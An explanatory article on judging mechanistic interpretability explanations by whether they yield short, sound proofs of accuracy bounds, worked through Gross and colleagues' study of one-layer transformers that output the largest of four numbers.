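# Judging interpretability explanations by whether they suffice to prove behaviour

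## What does it mean to judge an explanation by what it proves?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains a trained neural network by describing the algorithm its weights implement. Researchers have published many such explanations, but they have no agreed way to tell a good one from a bad one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a demanding test in which researchers use an explanation to prove a claim about how the network behaves, then judge the explanation by how strong the claim is and how short the proof is.

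### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers by doing arithmetic with many constants called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are good. After that, the weights stay fixed and determine what the network computes for any input. It does this in layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its input. Researchers call these intermediate results activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the input.

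Most of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition. With nothing else, any stack of layers would collapse into a single layer, so designers put a simple nonlinear function in between. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Even one ReLU can do something useful. The tiny network

b + ReLU(a − b)

outputs the larger of two numbers a and b. When a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference; when it is not, the ReLU adds nothing.

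Most language models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in toy experiments, plain integers). Each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the two parts of a typical layer: attention, which mixes information across tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which applies a nonlinear function to each token on its own. At each position, attention computes a score for every token up to that point, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives shares that add up to one. It then blends information from the tokens in those proportions. Saying that a network "attends to" a token means only that the token has a large share. The network finally outputs logits, one score for every token it could give as its answer, and predicts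 the token with the highest logit.

### What a mechanistic explanation looks like

Researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque. A mechanistic explanation is an attempt to make sense of this complexity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the parts of the network that carry it out.

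Gross and colleagues chose a very simple case, training small transformers with a single attention layer to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Their explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They locate these steps in two products of weight matrices, one that sets the attention scores and one that turns the attended numbers into logits.

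The explanation "attend to the largest and copy it" is less complete than it sounds. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4 on average. In the list 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 has a weight of 3.4 against 1 for each 39, so it gets about 53% of the attention and the 39s get the other 47%. Whether the network still outputs 40 depends on how cleanly it copies, which the explanation doesn't specify.

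### Plausible and wrong

Incompleteness is the mild form of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods return plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing at all. In its own demonstration, a simple classifier reading the activations of a randomised language model could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones. (Presumably the words of the reviews carried the information, and the random arithmetic failed to destroy it.)

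Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a short list of supposedly meaningful features. Autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, so a high score of this kind is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

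Ladner and Althoff swapped a single word in the input for a synonym and compared the twenty most active features before and after. For one autoencoder on GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer fell to 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. In their illustration, a light paraphrase changes the features an auditor sees from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Some of the instability comes from the network itself, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-word swaps, so the instability alone does not show that the explanation is faulty.

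Even a perfect match with behaviour can leave doubt about whether an explanation is right, because many explanations may match equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit, meaning every subset of its parts that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average.

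Published papers have also disagreed in this way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with the same design and the same algebraic task, but each described a different algorithm.

### Matching the network and simplifying it

An explanation has to match the network, which researchers call faithfulness, and it has to be simpler than the network. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The full list of weights matches the network perfectly without simplifying anything, and a statement like "It usually gets the answer right" is simple but isn't based on the weights.

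Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but concede that the right measure of simplicity is an open question. One could count the parts an explanation mentions, the bits it takes to write down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Proof is appealing partly because it provides a measure of simplicity, the work needed to check the proof, as well as a measure of how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour.

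### The proposed test

The test begins with a property, a precisely stated claim about behaviour. In the general form that Gross and colleagues use, the claim concerns an average score. Given a network M, a distribution over inputs t with correct answers l, and a scoring function f, the claim is

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

that is, the expected score is at least b. Suppose f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely. Then the left side is simply accuracy, and with b = 0.95 the claim reads "the network is right on at least 95% of inputs". The number b is a lower bound: the true value provably does not fall below it.

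Proving a bound on a network's accuracy doesn't always require understanding the network. Every network's accuracy is at least 0%, a vacuous bound that takes no computation to prove. At the other extreme, running the network on every input and counting the right answers gives the exact accuracy. For four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on a random half of the inputs and counting the rest as failures proves a bound of roughly half the true accuracy with half the computation. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the method, draws this baseline as a straight line from the trivial proof to the brute-force one. An explanation earns credit if it leads to a tighter bound than the baseline for the same amount of computation.

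The test is whether an explanation makes possible a sound, short proof of a tight bound for a given network and property. Soundness means that the method must never certify a false claim, even when the explanation is wrong. A proof is short, or compact, if checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input. A bound is tight if it is close to the true value, and Gross and colleagues measure tightness as the ratio of the two. In practice, a program called a verifier computes the bound from the weights and the explanation.

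The two-number network shows the idea in miniature. Suppose training left its weights slightly off, so that it computes

0.999b + 1.002 × ReLU(a − b),

and suppose the inputs are again integers from 0 to 63. The explanation is that the network computes b + ReLU(a − b), the exact maximum. The difference between the two expressions is −0.001b + 0.002 × ReLU(a − b), which lies between −0.063 and 0.126 whatever a and b are. The output, rounded to the nearest integer, is therefore right on all 4,096 pairs, and a line of arithmetic has replaced 4,096 runs.

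A worse explanation is that the network copies b. This omits the ReLU term, which can be anything from 0 to about 63. A proof that uses only that range cannot certify any pair, so the bound drops to 0%, even though "copies b" is a fair description on just over half of the inputs. Raising the bound requires working out when the ReLU term is zero, which is the information missing from the explanation.

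The test measures both proof length and how tight the bound is, and shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds. One explanation is better than another if it gives a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. If its proof is shorter but its bound is looser, the test alone does not rank the two.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that rigorous knowledge of a mechanism "should yield a guarantee on the model's performance". *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) adds that the better the understanding, the shorter the proof. This is a conviction rather than a theorem, because someone could understand a mechanism quite well and still lack the mathematics to bound the errors in the description.

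### Why a property, and why a proof

An explanation passes or fails the test only with respect to a particular property. For example, "attends to larger numbers and copies them" may suffice to prove a bound on accuracy for lists of four numbers but be useless for proving how large the winning logit is. Even when the accuracy bound is tight, a proof that the network is right on at least 95% of lists need not identify the lists in the other 5%.

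Accuracy is only one possible choice of property. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) lists several for circuits, including whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a declared set, and whether its decisions stay the same when the input changes in ways irrelevant to the task. Without some property there is nothing to prove, so the test cannot be used to grade an explanation offered only as "how the network works".

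For someone who only wants to know a network's accuracy, testing it on a random sample is usually the better choice, because it takes very little computation. If the network gets 10,000 randomly drawn lists of four right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%. This is not a proof, because the bound has a small chance of being wrong, allows about 5,000 failures among the 16.8 million possible lists, and applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. The test also gives no information about the explanation, since the network would get the same score whatever anyone believed about how it works. A proof much shorter than brute force, by contrast, has to use some real regularity in the weights.

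Researchers can also test an explanation by sampling, checking on many inputs whether a proposed circuit agrees with the full network. In experiments on image networks, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*) found that even tiny perturbations could break this agreement for circuits chosen by sampling. Searching deliberately for bad inputs helps, but an attack that finds one bad input cannot rule out a worse one, as Ladner and Althoff note of their own paraphrases.

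This test draws on three lines of research. Compact proofs, the programme that Gross and colleagues began, uses explanations to prove bounds on a network's overall performance. So far this has worked only for very small networks, and in *Interactions between crosscoder features* the bounds for a full story-writing model are still vacuous. Causal abstraction checks whether changing a variable in the proposed algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Verification by abstraction, which grew out of the formal checking of software and hardware, replaces the network with a simpler object that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more, so a guarantee for the simpler object also holds for the network.

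## How is an explanation turned into a proof?

A compact proof combines a calculation on one network with an argument that covers every network of the same design. Gross and colleagues call the calculation C and the argument Q. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q shows that this number never overstates the network's expected score, whatever the weights are:

C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))] for every network M′.

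Running C on the network of interest, M, then gives the b in the theorem "the expected score is at least b".

In the brute-force proof from the previous section, C averages the scores on all inputs, and Q is a single line, because that average is the expected score by definition. In the empty proof, C returns 0 and Q is just as short. Proofs between these two extremes need a more sophisticated C and a longer Q.

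Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that in practice C is ordinary code and Q is worked out with pen and paper. Because Q holds for any weights, researchers write it once and can then run C on as many networks as they like. Strictly speaking, the proof is Q plus a complete record of C's run, including every addition and multiplication. Any reasonable Q is much shorter than the list of weights, let alone the record, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the record alone.

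### Why a false explanation cannot raise the bound

Gross and colleagues built their explanation into C itself. Wu and colleagues made it a separate input. Their verifier has the form

V(weights, explanation)

and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The explanation is a string of text that labels each neuron with its role in the proposed algorithm. In this notation, soundness is the condition

V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy, for every possible explanation.

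"Every possible explanation" includes mistaken ones, dishonest ones and gibberish. Without the condition, the string could contain the claim that the network is 99% accurate, and a verifier that repeated this number would return 0.99 for a network that is right 40% of the time. A sound verifier uses the string only as a hint about which calculation to do. If the string labels two neurons as exact copies, the verifier can treat them as one, but it has to compare both sets of weights and loosen the bound to account for any difference.

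### Length, tightness and the curve between the extremes

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations and by how fast that number grows as the task gets bigger. They count the operations by running the code on placeholder arrays that have a shape but no contents. Both measures matter because a method that is practical for lists of four numbers may be impractical for lists of twenty. With 64 possible numbers, each extra place in the list multiplies the operations needed for brute force by at least 64. Wu and colleagues use the verifier's running time as a proxy for the operation count.

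The measure counts the time needed to check a proof but not the time needed to find it. Some of the proofs use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces. For these, Gross and colleagues count only the time needed to confirm that the pieces are valid and multiply back to the original matrix. Gross defends this in the interview with Filan on the grounds that nobody counts the hours a researcher spends studying a network either. The measure therefore has little to do with saving labour on a toy problem, since brute force on lists of four takes about a minute and a half, less than anyone needs to write a proof.

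On a plot of the bound against the length of the proof, the straight-line baseline can rise a little faster than in the previous section. The length of a proof doesn't include the work of finding it, so someone who already knows which inputs the network gets right can run only those. For a network with 80% accuracy, the line then reaches 80% after 80% of the runs and stays flat from there.

A single explanation usually gives several points on this plot, one for each limit on compute. Gross told Filan that he starts with a limit, such as compute that grows no faster than the cube of the number of possible tokens, and then looks for the way of splitting the inputs into cases that captures the most variation within that limit. Comparing two explanations fairly therefore means comparing their whole curves.

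### Margin against distance

Wu and colleagues set out a recipe for getting from an explanation to a bound. It has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised model, which is the network as it would be if the explanation were exactly true.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the idealised model's margin, meaning its logit for the right answer minus its highest logit for a wrong one.
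3. For each input, find an upper bound on the distance between the idealised model's logits and the real network's.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the distance. Their share of all inputs is the proved accuracy.

The recipe works because of a small piece of algebra. Write c for the right answer to some input and z for any wrong answer. The real network's lead for c over z is

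real(c) − real(z) = [ideal(c) − ideal(z)] − [ideal(c) − real(c)] − [real(z) − ideal(z)].

The first bracket is at least the margin. The other two are what the real network can lose relative to the ideal, and the distance in step 3 is their worst total:

distance = [ideal(c) − real(c)] + the largest |ideal(z) − real(z)| over wrong answers z.

So the real lead is at least the margin minus the distance. If this difference is positive, we know the real network gives the right answer without running it on that input. The two-number network in the previous section passed the same kind of test, with the rounding tolerance in place of the margin.

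The algebra also shows that exaggeration doesn't help, because the margin minus the distance can never exceed the real lead. If an explanation described a network ten times as confident as the real one, every margin would be ten times larger, but the distances would grow too.

This method saves work only if steps 2 and 3 take little computation. Running the idealised model on every input takes as much computation as running the real one. Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two elements of a group, an algebraic structure such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Their idealised model has a symmetry that makes the margin the same for every input, so one run is enough for step 2. For step 3, they use an inequality that bounds the distance on all inputs without computing every logit.

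Gross described the same division to Filan. One half of a proof explains how the idealised model gets the right answer, and this half changes with the task. The other half bounds the gap between that model and the real network, which he admitted is mostly fiddly matrix multiplication. This second half is more reusable, since the techniques from the max-of-four proofs also worked for networks trained on group operations and modular addition.

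Ladner and Althoff carry out something like the distance step on real language models. They feed the same activations to one layer of GPT-2 and to its interpretable stand-in, then subtract one output from the other. A verifier bounds the largest difference over a whole region of activations, built from variants of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the certified difference is below 1 on average, about as much as swapping synonyms can move the network's own activations. The certified difference grows in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so a loose verifier is not the only cause. The method has no margin step, so it certifies how well the stand-in matches a layer near one sentence but does not bound the model's accuracy.

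### An invented example

Suppose a network has ten possible inputs, and the idealised model gets each one right with a margin of 4. The distance bounds for these inputs are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3.5, 5, 6 and 9. Seven of these bounds are below 4, so the verifier certifies an accuracy of at least 70%.

The real network may still be right on all ten inputs. The tightness is then 0.7, and the missing 30% can have two causes. The distance bound may be loose, for example if the verifier could only prove that the distance on the eighth input is at most 5 when it is actually 2. Or the distance may actually be 5 but leave the answer correct, for example because the logits of the wrong answers fell instead of rising. The recipe does not distinguish these cases from an actual mistake, so it counts all three inputs as failures.

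Whether 70% is a good result depends on how much compute the proof takes. Suppose that, because of a symmetry, the margins take only one run of the idealised model, and the distance bounds together take as much compute as three runs. Four runs of brute force would certify only 40%, so the explanation beats the baseline. If the distance bounds took as much compute as nine runs, the total would be ten, and brute force would prove 100% with the same compute.

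A false explanation's idealised model might have the same margins but work nothing like the real network. If the distances are then around 30, the verifier certifies 0%.

A related test in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* is exact. It checks whether any small change to the final activations could flip a small circuit's choice between a single and a double closing quote. The last stage of the circuit is linear, so there is an exact formula for the most that such a change can reduce the margin. The choice is safe exactly when the margin is larger than that amount. The four-step recipe normally has only an upper bound on the distance, so the network may still be right on an input that fails the recipe's test.

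### Assuming the worst about what is left over

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means overwriting the parts of a network that the explanation treats as unimportant and checking whether the behaviour remains. They usually replace a part's value with zero, its average, or its value on another randomly chosen input. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of their networks that makes attention depend on a number's position in the list, average accuracy barely changed, going from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

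This is good evidence that the part rarely matters, but it isn't a proof, because zero is only one of the values that might have been tried. A proof requires what Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the values that would do the most damage to the claim. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer ahead by 2, and the unexplained part can shift that lead by anything from −3 to +3, with an average of 0. Under zero or average ablation, the lead stays at 2 and the answer is right. Under pessimal ablation, the lead becomes −1 and the input counts as a failure. The distance step is a pessimal ablation because it assumes that the whole gap between the real network and the idealised one does as much damage as the bound allows.

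Finding the worst case separately for every input could take as long as brute force. Gross and colleagues therefore put inputs into groups and replace each group with a few artificial inputs that are at least as hard as anything in it. If the network would answer those correctly, it answers every input in the group correctly.

One shortcut reduces the computation needed to prove a bound for the max-of-four networks. In these networks, one contribution to the logits depends on the largest number in the list and another depends on the last number. Each number has 64 possible values and there are 64 possible answers, so adding the two contributions in every combination takes 64³, or 262,144, additions. The shortcut first finds the most damaging last number for each answer, then adds the result to the other contribution. This takes about 4,096 comparisons and 4,096 additions, or about 8,192 operations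 in total. The drawback is that the most damaging last number may differ between answers. The bound then has to cover an impossible list, whose last number is, for example, 5 for one answer and 41 for another.

C bounds the score within each group of inputs and then averages over the groups, so a researcher who cares more about certain inputs can give the groups containing them more weight without redesigning the proof. However, the bound may get much worse if the earlier shortcuts were crudest on those inputs.

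### What remains informal

The proofs concern networks in exact arithmetic, but computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the same network running on hardware. Gross and colleagues explain that this could be repaired by proving limits on how far rounding can move both C's result and the network's score, then subtracting those limits from b, but they leave this to future research. Q is also a pen-and-paper argument, so it is open to human error, although Gross told Filan that it could be written in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step.

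A more serious gap lies between the explanation and the verifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. But someone must first turn the prose explanation into a program, and no theorem guarantees that the program is the best or fairest version of it. Wu and colleagues call this translation "itself informal, by necessity". When they wrote a verifier for another team's explanation, they assumed the worst about the many details of the weights that the explanation left unspecified. They concede that some of these assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

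A poor bound can reflect a poor explanation or a clumsy verifier. A tight bound is much harder to dismiss, since it is true however the verifier was written, but the original explanation may not be what made it tight. The person who writes the verifier can notice regularities in the weights that were not part of the explanation and build them in.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes to take the hand-written step out. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. If it described the network perfectly, the features alone would determine the network's output. The paper measures loss as the distance between the output and the right answer, which gives

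loss ≤ distance(real output, crosscoder's output) + distance(crosscoder's output, right answer).

Researchers can calculate the second term directly, and it measures how well the network would do if the crosscoder were exactly right. The first term is the distance step again. Once researchers have a general procedure for bounding it, they can apply that procedure to any network with a trained crosscoder, without writing a new proof for each task. For now the first term is too large to give a useful bound on a whole model, so researchers still write their verifiers by hand.

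## What happened in the first full test?

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 verifiers for transformers that output the largest of four numbers, and ran them on 151 trained networks. One of their proofs showed that accuracy was at least 95%, using about four million times less arithmetic than brute force. Attempts to reduce the arithmetic further lowered this bound to 70%, and eventually to about 30%.

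### The networks

The networks are about as simple as transformers get, with one layer, one set of attention scores, no multi-layer perceptron, and 32 activations to represent each number. Gross and colleagues wanted the easiest case for testing whether anyone can reason formally about a network with less work than running it on every possible input. They chose lists of four numbers because running the network on every input was not feasible for longer lists.

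Each of the 151 networks started training from a different random point. Each saw 384,000 random lists, under 2.5% of the possible ones, and training took less than an hour of processor time. In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross shows a network's output for the list 40, 62, 3, 0. The network gives 62 a logit of 32.6, compared with 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

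### The evidence for the explanation

The output of such a network splits exactly into separate contributions, and most of what matters fits into three tables of 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The attention table gives the score that each number receives, depending on which number comes last in the list. The last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at the last position.
- The copying table gives what each attended number adds to the logit of each possible answer.
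- The direct-path table gives what the last number adds to the logits without going through attention.

Two smaller tables record the effects of a number's position in the list, which are slight.

If the network simply attends more to larger numbers, a number's attention score should depend on its size and not on which number comes last. Gross and colleagues checked this with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into "rank-one" tables. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same row, and a singular value measures the table's size. The largest singular value of the attention table was about 7800 and the next was about 13, so a single pattern accounts for almost the whole table. The rows of that pattern are nearly identical, so the last number hardly matters, and the scores rise by about 1.24 per step along each row. Exponentiating that step gives the factor of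 3.4 mentioned earlier.

If the network copies what it attends to, the largest entry in each row of the copying table should be for the number itself. This holds for all but roughly the seven smallest numbers. These exceptions matter little because a number that small is the right answer only when every number in the list is that small, which happens on about 0.01% of lists. The entries of the direct-path table are only around 2.5, whereas the copying table's entry for a typical wrong answer is about 22 below the entry for the right one.

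Gross and colleagues worked all this out on one network, then confirmed the statistics on all 151. So far this is ordinary interpretability work, and it would have been a respectable explanation without any proof.

### Three distinct numbers are enough

Brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and certifies an accuracy of 0.9992 on average.

The next proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The verifier needs to check only "pure" lists, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. For example, the list 12, 30, 50, 20 has a maximum of 50 and ends in 20. Gross and colleagues proved that if their verifier certifies both 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, then the network must also be right on the original list.

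The obvious argument for this fails. It relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average, which is at its worst when all the weight is on the worst item. But this doesn't rule out a network that puts no attention on the maximum, so the resulting bound is 0%.

A better argument looks at how the average is formed. For any wrong answer, its lead over the right answer through attention is a fraction. The top adds up each number's contribution multiplied by its attention weight, and the bottom adds up the weights. Suppose that 50 and 20 together put −200 on the top and 10 on the bottom. Suppose also that 12 has weight 1 and favours the wrong answer by 5, while 30 has weight 3 and favours it by 1. Then the wrong answer's lead is

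12 and 12: (−200 + 5 + 5) / (10 + 1 + 1) = −190/12 ≈ −15.8

30 and 30: (−200 + 3 + 3) / (10 + 3 + 3) = −194/16 ≈ −12.1

12 and 30: (−200 + 5 + 3) / (10 + 1 + 3) = −192/14 ≈ −13.7

The top of the mixed fraction is the average of the two pure tops, and its bottom is the average of the two pure bottoms. A fraction built this way always lies between the other two. So if the wrong answer trails on both pure lists, it trails on the mixed list as well. (The real proof also has to deal with position, which it does by assuming the worst order.)

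The proof still uses pure lists to represent all the others, so the bound loses some accuracy. For example, there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 lists with maximum 50 and last number 20 that have one 50 in the first three places and smaller numbers in the other two. If the pure lists pass for 45 of the 50 smaller numbers, the proof certifies 3 × 45² = 6,075 of these lists. It counts any list containing one of the five failing numbers as a mistake, even if the network gets it right.

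The cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 95.31% on average, using about 2²⁵ operations. Running the network on individual lists with the same compute would certify an accuracy of about 0.00002%.

Most of the cubic proof's saving in computation at this size comes from working out the tables once and looking up their entries, whereas brute force runs the whole network afresh for every list. In his talk, Gross counts 1,048,576 cases for the cubic proof, only sixteen times fewer than for brute force. Both the tables and the argument about pure lists apply to any transformer of this design, whatever it has learned. The proof needs very little knowledge of the trained network. Gross told Filan that the only insight it requires is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as error.

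The smaller number of cases matters much more on longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them on lists of five, ten or twenty numbers. For numbers from 0 to 63, the cubic bounds were 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, and each took under two minutes to compute. Brute force on lists of twenty would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. This is the study's most convincing result, because no one could have obtained the guarantee by running the network on every possible list.

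### Going below the cube

The remaining 100 proofs are "sub-cubic". They can cover pairs of numbers but not every combination of three, so they rely on more worst-case assumptions.

A sub-cubic proof mainly loses detail about the third number in a pure list. It uses a worst case in place of a separate check for each possible value. The worst case covers all numbers at least a certain gap below the maximum. It combines the most attention any of them draws with the strongest push any of them gives towards a wrong answer, even if no real number has both. If a list contains a number below the maximum by less than this gap, the proof counts the list as a mistake.

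Measurements on the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely show why a gap between the maximum and the other numbers helps. When the network attends to the maximum, the right answer usually leads by at least 7. Attention to a smaller number can push some wrong answer ahead by about 43. A number one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, which reduces its push to around 13, and that could still overturn the answer. The push falls to about 1.1 for a number three below the maximum and about 0.3 for a number four below. The details of the copying table therefore matter mainly for near ties, and a crude worst-case estimate is enough for the rest.

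The gaps are typically between 1 and 5, and relying on them means giving up on about 6.9% of lists for that network. Finding the best gaps took longer than brute force, at least with the simple method that Gross and colleagues used. The search doesn't lengthen the proof, which only has to store the gaps and check that they work.

Sub-cubic proofs also find the worst last number separately from the maximum, using the shortcut from the previous section. With all these assumptions, the average bound is only 0.349.

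### The mean+diff trick

Much of the lost accuracy comes from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose that one part of the right answer's lead depends on the last number and another part depends on the maximum, and that there are two wrong answers to beat, A and B:

| Part of the lead | Over A | Over B |
|---|---|---|
| Last number is 5 | 4 | −4 |
| Last number is 9 | 5 | −3 |
| Maximum is 40 | 2 | 9 |
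| Maximum is 50 | 3 | 10 |

The smallest real lead is 5, over B, when the last number is 5 and the maximum is 40. Finding this directly means checking every combination of last number, maximum and wrong answer, which is the cubic loop the proof is meant to avoid. Adding the worst entry from each half of the table is quicker but gives −4 + 2 = −2. The proof would then count these lists as mistakes, although the −4 and the 2 are leads over different wrong answers, B and A.

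The mean+diff trick first averages over the last number, which gives an average lead of 4.5 over A and −3.5 over B. Adding the worst maximum for each answer gives 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 for A and −3.5 + 9 = 5.5 for B. The trick then takes the smaller total, 5.5, and corrects for the averaging. No entry is more than 0.5 below its average, so the lead is at least 5.5 − 0.5 = 5. In this example the bound is exact, even though the last number and the maximum were handled separately.

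In general, for any two functions f and g,

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [mean f(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − mean f(y)],

where mean f(y) is the average of f(x, y) over x. The inequality holds for any numbers, so the trick is always sound. It helps when f varies much less with x than with y, and it can make the bound worse when that isn't so. In the max-of-four networks, x is the last number, and the explanation already says that the last number hardly matters.

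This trick raises the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702, while the operation count stays at about 2²¹. The gain is smaller on lists of twenty, from 0.486 to 0.561.

### The cheaper versions

The sub-cubic proof still computes the attention and direct-path tables in full. That is easy with 64 possible numbers, but for a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, each table would have 2.5 billion entries. Gross and colleagues therefore tried to avoid computing the tables in full. Each table is a product of smaller matrices, and a "low-rank" proof computes only the table's dominant pattern exactly, then bounds the rest without fully multiplying out the matrices. The "quadratic" versions allow even less multiplication.

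These are the average results across the 151 networks, with operations rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Proof | Bound on accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ |
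| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ |

Going from low-rank to quadratic attention more than halves the bound, because the proof can no longer rule out that small leftovers in several matrices reinforce one another.

How a proof bounds the leftovers can matter even more than their size. Gross and colleagues compared two methods for the direct path. One uses only the leftover's largest singular value and certifies an accuracy of about 0.0003%. The other, which they call the max row-diff trick, tracks how much the entries within each row of a matrix can differ and certifies 63%. Both proofs start from the same explanation of the same networks, so the poor bound here was due to the verifier.

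As the last column shows, the versions designed to need less computation save nothing noticeable at this size. The low-rank attention proof takes more operations than the plain sub-cubic one and gives a slightly worse bound. The advantage of these versions is that the work grows more slowly as networks get larger. That advantage had not yet appeared when Gross and colleagues doubled the range of numbers to 128 and used lists of ten, because the plain sub-cubic and low-rank proofs all took about 2²⁴ operations.

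### Did shorter proofs use more understanding?

Gross and colleagues draw two conclusions from these results. The first is that shorter proofs use more understanding. To test this, they measured understanding by "unexplained dimensionality", which is how many free numbers it would still take to describe the network's behaviour if everything the proof assumes about its structure were true. A lower figure means the proof uses more understanding.

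Brute force makes no assumptions, so it needs 64 logits for each of 16.8 million lists, which is about a billion numbers, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof needs only the entries of three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which is 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs in the table above need between about 2¹² and 2¹³.

Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call the correlation "suggestive", which seems about right. Nearly all of the drop comes from the step between brute force and the cubic proof, which relies mostly on the design of the network. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the differences are small and don't follow the operation counts. The two measures are also related by construction, since a proof has to fill in by computation any table it leaves unexplained.

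Judged by their content, most of the proofs use little understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues admit that, until the low-rank proofs, their insights were mostly of the form "the model varies more along this axis than this other axis". They needed something close to "the network attends more to larger numbers" only when they stopped working out the attention table. Gross told Filan that even then, no proof uses the fact that the scores rise in nearly equal steps. A researcher would probably include that fact in any description of the network, but the test gives no credit for it.

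Gross and colleagues also argue the reverse, that finding a short proof can teach us something about the network. For instance, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row has little effect on the bound, so the direct path can't depend much on the last number. The inference is fair, but anyone could have seen the same thing by looking at the table.

### Did more faithful explanations give tighter bounds?

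The other conclusion is that, for proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. For this, Gross and colleagues used the natural variation among their 151 networks. Some proofs treat the attention table as exactly rank-one, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. The ratio of the table's two largest singular values measures how close the table is to rank-one, and it averages about 620, with a standard deviation of about 130.

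The bounds were tighter where the ratio was higher. In the clearest case, the fitted line had an R² of 0.41, so the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. An increase of 130 in the ratio went with an increase of about 0.026 in tightness. For the other sets of networks, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

This is modest support. In the clearest case, the proofs bound the leftover part of the attention table by its largest singular value, so a larger leftover necessarily weakens them. The experiment also applies the same explanation to different networks, so it does not test whether the method helps a researcher choose between two explanations of one network.

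Across all the proofs together, however, those that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Understanding lets a proof leave out more of the network, which loosens the bound unless the explanation is perfect.

### What the study left undone

Gross and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It used a toy task and networks with neither multi-layer perceptrons nor layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use. The proofs also produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks. Everything important in the explanation came from ordinary interpretability methods.

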